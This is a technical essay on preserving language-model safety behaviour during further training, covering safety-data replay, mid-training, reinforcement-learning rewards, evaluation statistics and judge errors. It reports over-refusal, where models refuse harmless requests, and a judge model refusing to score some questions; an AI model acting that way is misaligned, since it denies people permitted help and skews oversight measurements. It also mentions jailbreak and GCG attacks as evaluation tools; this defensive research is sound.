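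The law behind the 1% rule predicts average loss over ordinary text, where the opening words of refusals are extremely rare, so the rule doesn't show that 1% is a safe amount of refusal data. If those words made up one token in a million and their loss rose from 0.05 to 5, the model would almost stop refusing, but the average loss would rise by only about 0.000005.

Replaying pretraining text may not protect refusals, because most refusal training happens after pretraining. If elasticity is even roughly right, replay strengthens the pull of pretraining and draws the model away from its safety training. In Guo and colleagues' run on Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack success rate rose steeply even though general knowledge hardly declined.

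### A replay recipe

Suppose a developer has already fine-tuned a model on the invented mixture and now wants to train it on 60,000 chemistry examples. Replaying all 3,000 safety examples once would give a 4.8% share, or about six per batch of 128. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Run a short test without replay at two or three learning rates. Choose the lowest rate that learns chemistry in acceptable time, and record how much ASR rises.
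2. Use the original safety data if they are available, including the harmless look-alikes. Otherwise, generate requests and answers with the aligned model before any new training starts.
3. Have a classifier and a person check a sample of the target answers. Remove any that comply with a harmful request, and rewrite those that refuse a harmless one.
4. Find requests that the aligned model answers unsafely and write safe answers to them. Keep their proportion of the safety data fixed when changing the replay share.
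5. Compare shares of 1%, 5% and 10%, with replay spread evenly through the run.
6. Train on the corrected answers with the ordinary SFT loss. For requests that the model already handles well, try a KL penalty towards the aligned model.
7. Measure ASR, over-refusal and chemistry performance at several checkpoints, starting within the first 100 updates.
8. If safety has still slipped, try mixing the finished parameters with the original ones before training again.

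Several signs suggest that the replay needs changing:

- **ASR is higher with replay than without it.** The safety answers are probably worse than the model's own. Stop and check them before adding more.
- **ASR falls at a small share and rises at a larger one.** Check whether the larger set contains proportionally fewer hard cases or covers fewer kinds of harm.
- **ASR jumps in the first few dozen updates.** The learning rate may be too high for the amount of replay.
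- **The loss on replayed refusals is near zero, but ASR rises on new requests.** The model has memorised the replay pool, which needs different examples.
- **ASR stays low while over-refusal climbs.** Add harmless look-alikes before reducing the number of refusals.
- **Chemistry stops improving when replay gets stronger.** The model may lack spare capacity, or the safety weight may be too high.

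## Training safety earlier or through reinforcement learning

Developers have to repeat replay in every new round of training, and those who release a model's weights can't make others do it. Safety would be easier to keep if the model learned it at a stage whose effects last, or if training used a method that damaged it less. Recent work tests both ideas by adding safety data before supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and by training with reinforcement learning.

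### Safety data before SFT

Mid-training comes between pretraining and SFT, and continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this stage to teach safety and general reasoning together. They started with 185,000 prompts, of which 23% were unsafe. For each prompt, the pretrained model wrote a short document about the goal, the relevant facts, the likely consequences and the best way to respond. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer, guided by a reference answer, and a larger model rejected poor attempts. The corpus contained about 200 million tokens, and one pass through it took roughly 1,000 updates.

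They then ran SFT on sets of 10,000 examples that were all safety data, half safety data or all general data. Each model wrote the answers in its own SFT set. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over seven tests.

| Qwen3 model | Before SFT | Safety-only SFT | Half and half | General-only SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, base | 30.4% | 18.7% | 17.2% | 26.3% |
| 1.7B, mid-trained | 8.4% | 7.4% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
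| 4B, base | 34.1% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| 4B, mid-trained | 6.6% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| 8B, base | 25.4% | 9.2% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| 8B, mid-trained | 4.9% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

The mid-trained models were safer after every kind of SFT and did better on capability tests. It is less clear that mid-training reduced the effect of removing safety data from SFT. Going from half safety data to none raised the smallest base model's ASR by 9.1 points and its mid-trained version's by only 2.3. At 4 billion parameters, the increases were similar (2.8 and 2.1 points), and at 8 billion, the base model's ASR fell slightly while the mid-trained model's rose.

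General-only SFT also made all three base models safer, probably because the "general" examples still taught a safety habit. Their answers began with reasoning about the user's intent and the consequences of replying, and the system prompt specified a "helpful and safe" assistant. Fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics and code data would be a harder test of whether models stay safe.

The share of safety data still mattered within mid-training. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of unsafe prompts for the 4B model while keeping the total amount of data fixed. They measured ASR on three tests and over-refusal on XSTest, without any SFT.

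| Unsafe share of prompts | ASR | Over-refusal | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2 |
| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0 |

The same pattern appears in SFT, where the first part of the safety data brings most of the improvement and the rest mostly adds over-refusal. Developers who move safety training to an earlier stage still have to choose what share of the data to devote to safety.

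### Stage, amount and authorship

Mid-training also gave the models much more safety data. It included about 42,600 unsafe prompts, while the half-and-half SFT set had 4,500 safety examples for training. Even with general-only SFT, a mid-trained model had been trained on about nine times as many harmful prompts as a base model given the half-and-half mixture. The main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of introducing safety data earlier from the effect of using more of it.

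One experiment on the 4B model holds the data constant. When Zhao and colleagues used the mid-training reasoning examples as SFT data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 22.8%, compared with 7.5% when they used the same examples for mid-training. The direct SFT model had learned narrowly. It fulfilled only 3.3% of requests on WildJailbreak, which supplied some of the training prompts, but 44.8% on JailbreakHub, which supplied none. The mid-trained model fulfilled 28.7% on WildJailbreak and 9.7% on JailbreakHub.

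But both runs started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment compares two ways of training rather than an early stage with a late one. According to the settings given for each stage, SFT made three passes over the data and computed the loss only on answers, while mid-training made one pass and computed the loss on every token, including the prompts. SFT's extra passes may have caused overfitting. The 22.8% also looks like a weak baseline, since ordinary SFT on only 10,000 self-written examples, half of them safety data, reached 10.8%.

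Two other comparisons used more early data than Zhao and colleagues' method did. One set of models trained on 2.7 billion tokens from an earlier project called Safety Pretraining, and another on 1.3 billion from *Alignment Pretraining*. At 8 billion parameters, their ASRs after half-and-half SFT were 5.0% and 4.6%, below the base model's 12.6%. After general-only SFT they were 15.9% and 18.0%, above the base model's 11.6%. So a large amount of early safety data can appear to work after half-and-half SFT but give no protection after general-only SFT. However, a different model wrote the SFT answers for these two sets of models, which may have made their safety easier to overwrite.

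Who writes the data seems to matter at both stages. Before SFT, a mid-training corpus written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the same prompts worked nearly as well as the self-written one. After general-only SFT, the 4B model trained on Sonnet's corpus had an ASR of 14.9% over nine tests, compared with 9.4% for the self-written corpus and 12.1% with no mid-training. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models tend to keep safe answers better when the wording is close to what they would have written themselves.

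Early training didn't protect Minder and colleagues' models either, since they met written values throughout pretraining and still needed replay to keep their refusals.

### A 5% weight in reinforcement learning

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually specific figures on safety in a large reinforcement learning run. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI trained one teacher model for coding and other long tasks and another for safety and general alignment, then distilled both into the final model. As in OPSA, the teachers corrected the final model's own answers token by token.

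Safety examples made up 1.6% of the second teacher's SFT data. During its reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the data mixture, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Safety tasks may contribute more or less than 5% of each update, because Wu and colleagues found that gradients can differ greatly in size between tasks.

The reward depends on whether the model refuses the right requests. *AlphaAlign* (2025) describes a very simple version, in which a checker decides whether the final answer is a refusal and compares the result with the prompt's label:

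- harmful prompt: refusing is correct;
- harmless prompt: answering is correct.

Beam's judge applies the same rule but also counts a redirection to something safe as a refusal. Its input includes the intent behind a jailbreak or, for a task with tools, the unsafe action. Such a reward takes little compute, but it doesn't distinguish a useful answer to a harmless request from a poor one.

The ratio of one harmless task to five harmful ones encourages the model to refuse when it is unsure. A model that refused everything would pass five out of six safety tasks. If every pass earns the same reward, refusing an ambiguous request earns more reward on average than answering it, unless the evidence favours "harmless" by more than five to one. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless tasks, answering would earn more whenever the evidence favoured "harmless" at all.

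The results moved in the predicted direction. During reinforcement learning, the teacher's rate of refusing or redirecting harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Distillation then lowered the first rate by 4.4% and raised the second by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the previous stage, the two stages together raised the first rate by 3.5% and lowered the second by 1.6%.

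The finished model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Working backwards gives about 93% and 74% for the safety-trained teacher. Testing only that teacher would have made the model Reflection AI released look safer and much more over-cautious than it was. The other teacher, which had no dedicated safety training, may have made the final model more likely to answer, though a different balance of prompts in distillation could have had the same effect.

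Model size also changed the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In an early experiment with the same data and recipe, increasing the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms and its pass rate on harmful requests by 3.1%. A ratio of harmful to harmless tasks that makes a small model too cautious may therefore suit a larger one.

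### Dropping mastered tasks

Before reinforcement learning, Reflection AI removed the safety tasks that the model already handled reliably after SFT. Because the total weight stayed at 5%, this worked as automatic resampling. Suppose a kind of task i has n_i examples and the model has mastered a fraction m_i of them. After the filter, its share of the safety tasks is

n_i(1 − m_i) / Σ n_j(1 − m_j)

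Suppose a training set has 800 direct requests, of which the model has mastered 95%, and 200 jailbreaks, of which it has mastered 40%. A filter that removes mastered tasks leaves 40 direct requests and 120 jailbreaks, raising the jailbreaks' share from 20% to 75%. Each remaining task also appears 6.25 times as often as it would without the filter, because training draws from 160 tasks instead of 1,000. The filter makes these changes without anyone having to decide in advance which kinds of harm deserve more weight.

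The fixed weight also avoids the problem with Kang and colleagues' filter, under which the safety share would shrink as the model improved.

The method has three risks:

- **Labelling errors become more common.** If ten of the 1,000 tasks have the wrong label and the model "fails" all of them, they grow from 1% of the tasks to 6%.
- **Harmless tasks can disappear.** A model that answers most look-alikes correctly after SFT will lose most of them from the data, and then nothing holds back over-refusal. The developer should filter harmful and harmless tasks separately and set their ratio afterwards.
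- **Mastered behaviour can slip.** The filter uses the model as it was before the run. Putting a few of the easy tasks back, or running the filter again partway through, would catch a decline.

### Capability rewards and safety

Reinforcement learning often includes no safety tasks. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that it can still preserve safety if the reward depends on something checkable, such as whether a mathematics answer is correct or a program runs.

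In their theory, training maximises the success rate minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose a model can approach a prompt in several ways, and approach r succeeds with probability g(r). The best solution changes the probability of each approach to

new probability of r ∝ old probability of r × exp(g(r)/β)

Training favours approaches that succeed, so the safety rate stays the same if success and safety are statistically independent. If successful approaches are more or less safe than the others, the rate can change by at most √χ², where χ² measures how far the probabilities after training are from those before.

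For example, a model might use two approaches equally often. The careful one succeeds in 50% of cases and is safe in 90%, while the other succeeds in 60% and is safe in 70%. The safety rate starts at 80%. With β = 0.1, training raises the share of the less safe approach to 73%, and safety falls to 75.4%. With β = 0.001, the model uses only the less safe approach, and safety falls to 70%.

Cho and colleagues used values of β no higher than 0.001 in their runs. At 0.001, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets the penalty for a KL divergence of 10, so the penalty barely constrains the model. The bound on how much safety can change is also weak. If a model goes from solving a problem half the time to solving it every time, χ² is 1 and the bound allows safety to change by 100 percentage points.

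The independence condition also does not guarantee that a real network keeps its refusals, because learning mathematics changes parameters that refusals also use. A mathematics reward is zero for any answer to a harmful request, so in theory the best solution leaves those answers unchanged, but this assumes that the model can adjust its answers to each prompt separately.

The experiments are more informative than the theory. Cho and colleagues compared eight trained models with their starting models. Six had been trained by reinforcement learning and two by SFT on worked solutions. They report that, on average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points with reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 with SFT. The table shows the change for each run, averaged over their five test sets and weighted by the number of prompts in each.

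| Starting model | Capability training | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% → 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% → 51.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.0% → 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% → 15.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.5% → 16.9% |
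| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.8% → 13.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% → 25.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% → 44.1% |

The average improvement comes entirely from two runs on a mathematics model that gave harmful answers more than half the time. In the other four runs, the rate of harmful answers rose by 0.7 to 4.0 points. The 32B assistant is the most relevant case for a developer who wants to keep a safe model safe, and its rate on the largest test set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, which is too large a rise to attribute to chance. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code did some damage to safety but far less than these two SFT runs.

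### Evidence of safety lost

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) write in *CoSMo-RL* that "safety forgetting" is a common failure when a model is trained further on complex tasks. They therefore first used reinforcement learning to build general skills in a model that reads images and text, then trained safety, values and general skills together. The model's score on one safety test rose from 70.4% to 90.9%, and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts it answered rose from 91.2% to 99.2%. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 86.3% to 74.9%.

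Ding and colleagues' recipe worked, but it is weak evidence of forgetting because they didn't compare doing safety training before the complex tasks with doing it after. They did compare different rewards and different orders of image and text training.

Zhao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning without any safety prompts or safety reward. Like Kang and colleagues, they used GRPO, which scores each answer against the average for its prompt. After this run, the 4B base model was 13.2 points less safe than after a run that mixed safety and general prompts. For the mid-trained model, the difference was only 1.4 points. When both models trained on the mixed prompts, the mid-trained one finished 5.9 points safer.

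The 13.2-point gap is between the final results of two runs, so it doesn't measure a decline from the base model, which had an ASR of 34.1% and no safety training. Much of the gap may come from safety behaviour that the model never learned, in which case the result doesn't conflict with Cho and colleagues' findings.

The rewards also differed. A mathematics checker's score does not depend on how willing the model is to help with dangerous requests. In Zhao and colleagues' general-only run, a language model graded answers to general prompts for task performance, and a refusal would normally get a low grade. That reward favours a general tendency to comply, so in the theory's terms, success and safety are no longer independent.

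The large safety losses under SFT may come more from the data than from the method. The two SFT models imitated long solutions that another model had written, while reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Fine-tuning the 32B assistant on its own correct solutions to the same problems would show how much of the difference depends on who wrote the solutions. If the assistant stayed about as safe as it did under reinforcement learning, developers could get much of the safety benefit with ordinary SFT.

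### Controlling only the last stage

A company that fine-tunes someone else's finished model can't add safety data to the earlier stages, but it can choose which model to start from. Published ASR figures are a poor guide to that choice. The 8B models with early safety data from the two older projects looked much safer than the base model, but not after SFT without safety examples. A better test is to fine-tune each candidate briefly on a sample of the company's own data, without safety examples, and measure ASR and over-refusal.

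The company can also change how it teaches the task. If a program can check the answers, reinforcement learning is worth trying, with every checkpoint tested on a set of harmful requests. Otherwise, the starting model can rewrite the training answers in its own words, and the company can keep the rewrites that agree with the originals. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their mid-trained models on answers written by Sonnet instead of by the models themselves, the average attack success rate across the three mixtures rose from 5.9% to 9.4% at 4 billion parameters and from 3.9% to 6.7% at 8 billion.

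Someone with a pretrained model's weights could run the mid-training too. For the 4B model, it took nine hours on four GPUs, after three to five days of generating and filtering the data. Getting enough prompts would be harder, since the method uses 42,600 unsafe ones, 14 times the number of examples in the invented mixture's whole safety set. Nobody seems to have tested the method on a finished assistant, where it might overwrite existing skills.

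Safety data is still needed in the last run, whichever of these choices developers make. The mid-trained models were safer when their SFT included safety examples, and replaying a few per cent of safety data takes far less work than changing an earlier stage.

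## Testing whether safety behaviour held

Training metrics can't show whether a model has become safe, so developers have to test the answers it writes. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, preference training taught the model to rank a refusal above a harmful answer in almost every training pair. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful requests, because ranking two finished answers is a different task from starting an answer with a refusal.

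### The procedure

1. Test the starting model and keep a copy, so that every later result has the same reference point.
2. Train a second reference model on the capability data alone, with the same settings as the full run. If its attack success rate (ASR) rises, the capability data or the training settings are doing damage. The gap between this model and the one trained on the full mixture shows what the safety data add.
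3. Give each model harmful requests, harmless look-alikes and capability tests that its training data did not contain.
4. Fine-tune all the models on the same harmless data, without safety examples.
5. Repeat the tests.
6. Read a sample of the answers from both rounds.

Steps 4 and 5 can change which model looks best. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one version of Mistral 7B gave fewer harmful answers than another before further training (15.7% compared with 18.3%), but more afterwards (85.2% compared with 73.2%).

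A third reference model, fine-tuned on the same prompts but with answers it wrote itself, can help explain a loss of safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on two sets of everyday questions, once with the original answers and once with answers the model had written itself. It fulfilled far fewer harmful requests after training on its own answers than after training on the original ones. If the same happens with a developer's data, the unfamiliar answers are a more likely cause of the loss than the training settings.

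Each model also needs the prompt format it learned in training. When the Manacá developers tried chat formats that their model was not trained on, it answered a question about photosynthesis by describing a photo. Short length limits also cause errors. A limit of 512 tokens cut off up to 32% of answers in their comparison, so they regenerated all the answers with a limit of 1,024. A confused or unfinished answer may count as safe only because it contains nothing usable.

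### How many requests to test

A small test leaves a wide range of possible refusal rates. If a model refuses a fraction p of n requests, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Small test sets give imprecise estimates of refusal and attack success rates. If a model refuses 15 of 16 harmful requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate runs from 72% to 99%. Even 16 refusals out of 16 are compatible with a true rate of 81%. The final Manacá model refused 212 of 218 harmful requests (97.2%), which gives an interval of 94.1% to 98.7%. For a measured attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, the interval is 2.2% to 11.2% with 100 requests and 3.3% to 7.6% with 400.

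When two models answer the same requests, a paired test can detect smaller differences than a test that treats their results as independent. Suppose that on 218 harmful requests, both models fail on 8, only model A fails on 12 and only model B fails on 3. Their ASRs are 9.2% and 5.0%, and a test that assumes independence gives a p-value of about 0.09. McNemar's test, which is paired, uses only the 15 requests on which the models differ. If the models were equally safe, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time.

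Comparing models request by request can also reveal differences that don't appear in the totals. The Manacá model and another Portuguese model each refused 17 of 184 harmless prompts, but they didn't refuse any of the same ones.

### Errors by automated judges

A larger test doesn't correct a faulty judge. The Manacá developers found that their judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety questions in one test, whichever model had answered them. The software treated these refusals as normal responses and averaged the other four scores. The same two questions were also missing from eight earlier reports, without any warning.

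Missing scores can matter a great deal. If a judge scores 180 of 200 answers and marks 18 as harmful, the reported ASR is 10%. Even if every score is right, the ASR for all 200 answers could be from 9% to 19%, depending on the 20 unscored answers.

Searching for refusal phrases avoids this problem but misses refusals with unusual wording. Such a search counted six of the Manacá model's 218 answers as failures to refuse. The developers read the six and found that four were refusals that the search had missed. They counted only one as a real safety failure.

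A judge's scores also depend on its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same answers to 400 harmful requests under twelve sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The safest and least safe of the six tested models kept their ranks, but the models in between often swapped places. Most of the variation came from copyright requests, for which the harmful rate varied by 39.6 percentage points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. The experiment included no human labels, so it doesn't show which instructions were right.

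Changing the judge has a similar effect. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of 190 conversation turns as full compliance, while GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7% that way. The choice of judge probably matters most for ambiguous subjects. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that six judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe financial advice but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence.

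Answers to jailbreaks are even harder to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes 6,642 answers, mostly to jailbreaks, that one automated judge had marked as harmful. People rated only 1,437 of them harmful, and four other automated judges did little better than guessing on average. The sample contained no answers that the first judge had marked as safe, so it doesn't show how many harmful answers that judge missed. The paper also cites research in which an apologetic opening shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, so a model trained on stock apologies could look safer than it is.

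To correct for these errors, people need to check answers that the judge marked as safe as well as those it marked as harmful. Suppose a judge marks 40 of 500 answers as harmful, for an ASR of 8%. People agree about 28 of the 40, then find 2 harmful answers in a random 100 of the remaining 460. The corrected ASR is

(28 + 460 × 0.02) / 500 = 7.4%

Checking only the 40 would have given 5.6%. A second judge from a different model family helps in choosing what else to read, because the answers on which the two judges disagree are the most likely to contain errors.

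*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) recommends publishing the judge's error rates with the safety results, including the share of harmful answers it catches and how often it wrongly flags safe answers to risky requests. A report should also state how it counts disputed answers and how many of the judge's outputs the software could read.

### Repeated answers and training runs

A model may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends judging at least three. Sampling at temperature 0, which makes answers less random, reduced the rate of these reversals from 19.4% to 7.8%. Developers should still test at the temperature users will get.

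Results also vary between training runs. Fraser and colleagues trained five copies of each model on the same data, changing only the random seed. The largest gap was between a copy that fulfilled 73% of harmful requests after four epochs and another that fulfilled 82%. Part of that gap came from randomness in the answers. If a 9-point spread across five runs were typical, the average attack success rates of two methods would need to differ by about 6 points for the difference to be convincing with five runs each, or about 9 points with three runs each.

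### Overlap between training and test prompts

The Manacá developers searched 15,026 test items for any sequence of 13 words that also occurred in the training data. They found matches in 73 items, none of which came from the safety or over-refusal tests. This search misses paraphrases, and a request of fewer than 13 words can't match. Many harmful test requests are that short, so a developer should also look for shorter matches and for requests with similar meanings.

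Test requests can be too similar to the training data even when they share no text with it. One of Zhao and colleagues' models did well on jailbreaks from a source used in its training but badly on those from another source. A good test therefore includes at least one set of requests from an unrelated source, and some kinds of harm that the safety examples don't cover.

### Comparing methods fairly

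A developer comparing upweighting, upsampling and gradient projection should give each method the same starting model, capability data, safety examples and total compute. Projection needs roughly twice as much compute per update, so the developer should use the difference for more tuning or a larger model when testing the simpler methods.

How carefully a method is tuned can determine how well it performs. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, better training settings alone sharply lowered the attack success rate (ASR). In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. When they tuned nine variants and ordinary LoRA separately, the best results were within 1% to 2% of one another, although the best learning rates could differ by a factor of ten. Their tests covered skills such as mathematics and code,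 not safety.

The same problem probably affects safety comparisons. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that mixing in safety examples worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. A comparison at any other rate would make the rival method look better than it should. A reasonable budget is twelve runs per method, one for each combination of four learning rates and three strengths of safety training, followed by five seeds for the most promising settings. The developer should choose those settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the best score of twelve is partly luck.

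A single combined score is also a poor basis for comparison. When Xin and colleagues averaged translation quality over two languages, the ranking of three optimisation methods changed with the weight they gave to each language. The equivalent for safety is to plot ASR against over-refusal at several settings of each method. Here are some invented results:

| Method | ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
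| Safety weight 1 | 18% | 5% |
| Safety weight 5.2 | 10% | 8% |
| Safety weight 11 | 6% | 15% |
| Projection | 9% | 10% |

Projection has half the ASR of training with a weight of 1. But a straight line between the results for weights 5.2 and 11 gives an ASR of 8.9% at 10% over-refusal, so a weight of about 7 would probably do as well as projection. Projection is better only if its results are below the upweighting curve by a margin larger than the variation between seeds. The developer should redraw the curves after further training on harmless data, and leave out any setting that reduces capability too much.

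### From test results to causes

| What the tests show | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low ASR but high over-refusal | The data contain too few look-alikes, or the model refuses whenever it meets an alarming word | Replace some refusals with look-alikes, then test pairs of harmful and harmless requests that share the same alarming words |
| Low ASR on familiar requests only | Narrow learning or memorised examples | Test rewordings and new kinds of harm separately, then add examples of whichever the model fails |
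| Low ASR at first, high ASR after further training | Forgetting | Repeat the further training with 5% replay, and separately with a lower learning rate |
| A larger loss weight changes nothing | The model already fits the safety examples, or averaging over tokens leaves them with little weight | Compare the loss on the first five tokens of training refusals with the loss on new ones, and calculate the effective safety share |
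| High ASR at every checkpoint | Dilution | Train on the same safety examples with a tenth of the capability data |
| Two judges report very different ASRs | Judge error or an unclear definition of harm | Have people label the answers on which the judges disagree |

If giving the safety data more weight changes nothing, and the loss is low on the refusals used in training but high on new ones, the developer needs different safety examples. If the loss is still high on both sets of refusals, the safety data probably have less influence than the developer intended.

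### Tracing safety loss to capability examples

When ASR rises in the reference run without safety data, particular capability examples may be responsible. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for such examples in the Tülu 3 mixture. They computed a compressed gradient for each of the 939,343 training examples, using only the last four layers of a small model, Qwen3 0.6B. They did the same for 43,469 unsafe answers and grouped those answers into clusters.

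Each training example's score is essentially the inner product of its gradient with the average gradient of the nearest cluster. A high score means a training step on the example would also make the unsafe answers more likely, even if the example looks harmless. Reddy and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

Four models were fine-tuned on each version of the data, with three seeds, and then attacked with GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Each cell in the table below gives the average attack success rate (ASR), then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

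| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7 / 65.3 | 52.0 / 69.7 | 47.3 / 69.2 | 37.0 / 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 / 70.9 | 40.0 / 61.6 | 39.0 / 70.0 | 30.3 / 67.1 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 / 49.5 | 48.0 / 47.7 | 46.3 / 57.3 | 41.3 / 51.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 / 68.6 | 9.7 / 63.8 | 8.7 / 73.5 | 7.0 / 66.5 |

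SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) for every model. Random removal hardly helped the three small models, so having less data doesn't explain their improvement. For the 8-billion-parameter model, random removal accounted for 2.0 points of the 4.7-point drop in ASR. The paper's headline figure of "up to 22%" is a relative reduction, from 47.7% to 37.0% for Qwen. On attacks spread over several turns, SafeTulu lowered ASR by 3 to 7 points.

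Capability stayed about the same, and over-refusal was similar to that from training on all the data. But three of the four SafeTulu models refused more harmless prompts than the models trained after random removal, so part of their advantage in ASR may come from refusing more prompts in general.

Removing more data didn't keep helping. With 40% removed, Llama 3.2 1B's ASR was 39.0%, slightly higher than with all the data. The filter also removed about 40% of the examples in WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two of Tülu 3's safety sources. Their combined share of the mixture fell from 10.6% to about 8%, yet the models became safer. The removed WildJailbreak examples tended to be shorter, and the one printed in the paper is only a stock refusal, so the filter may have kept the more informative refusals.

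In the capability data, the filter more often removed simple coding tasks and solutions in which a Python program failed to run. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers may strengthen a general tendency to comply, but they haven't tested this by removing only those examples.

A developer who applies the filter to the invented mixture should decide separately whether to filter the safety data. Removing 60,000 of the 300,000 examples, including 40% of the safety examples, would lower the safety share from 1% to 0.75%. Exempting the safety examples would instead raise it to 1.25%. It is worth training a model on each version, and a third on a version with 60,000 capability examples removed at random.
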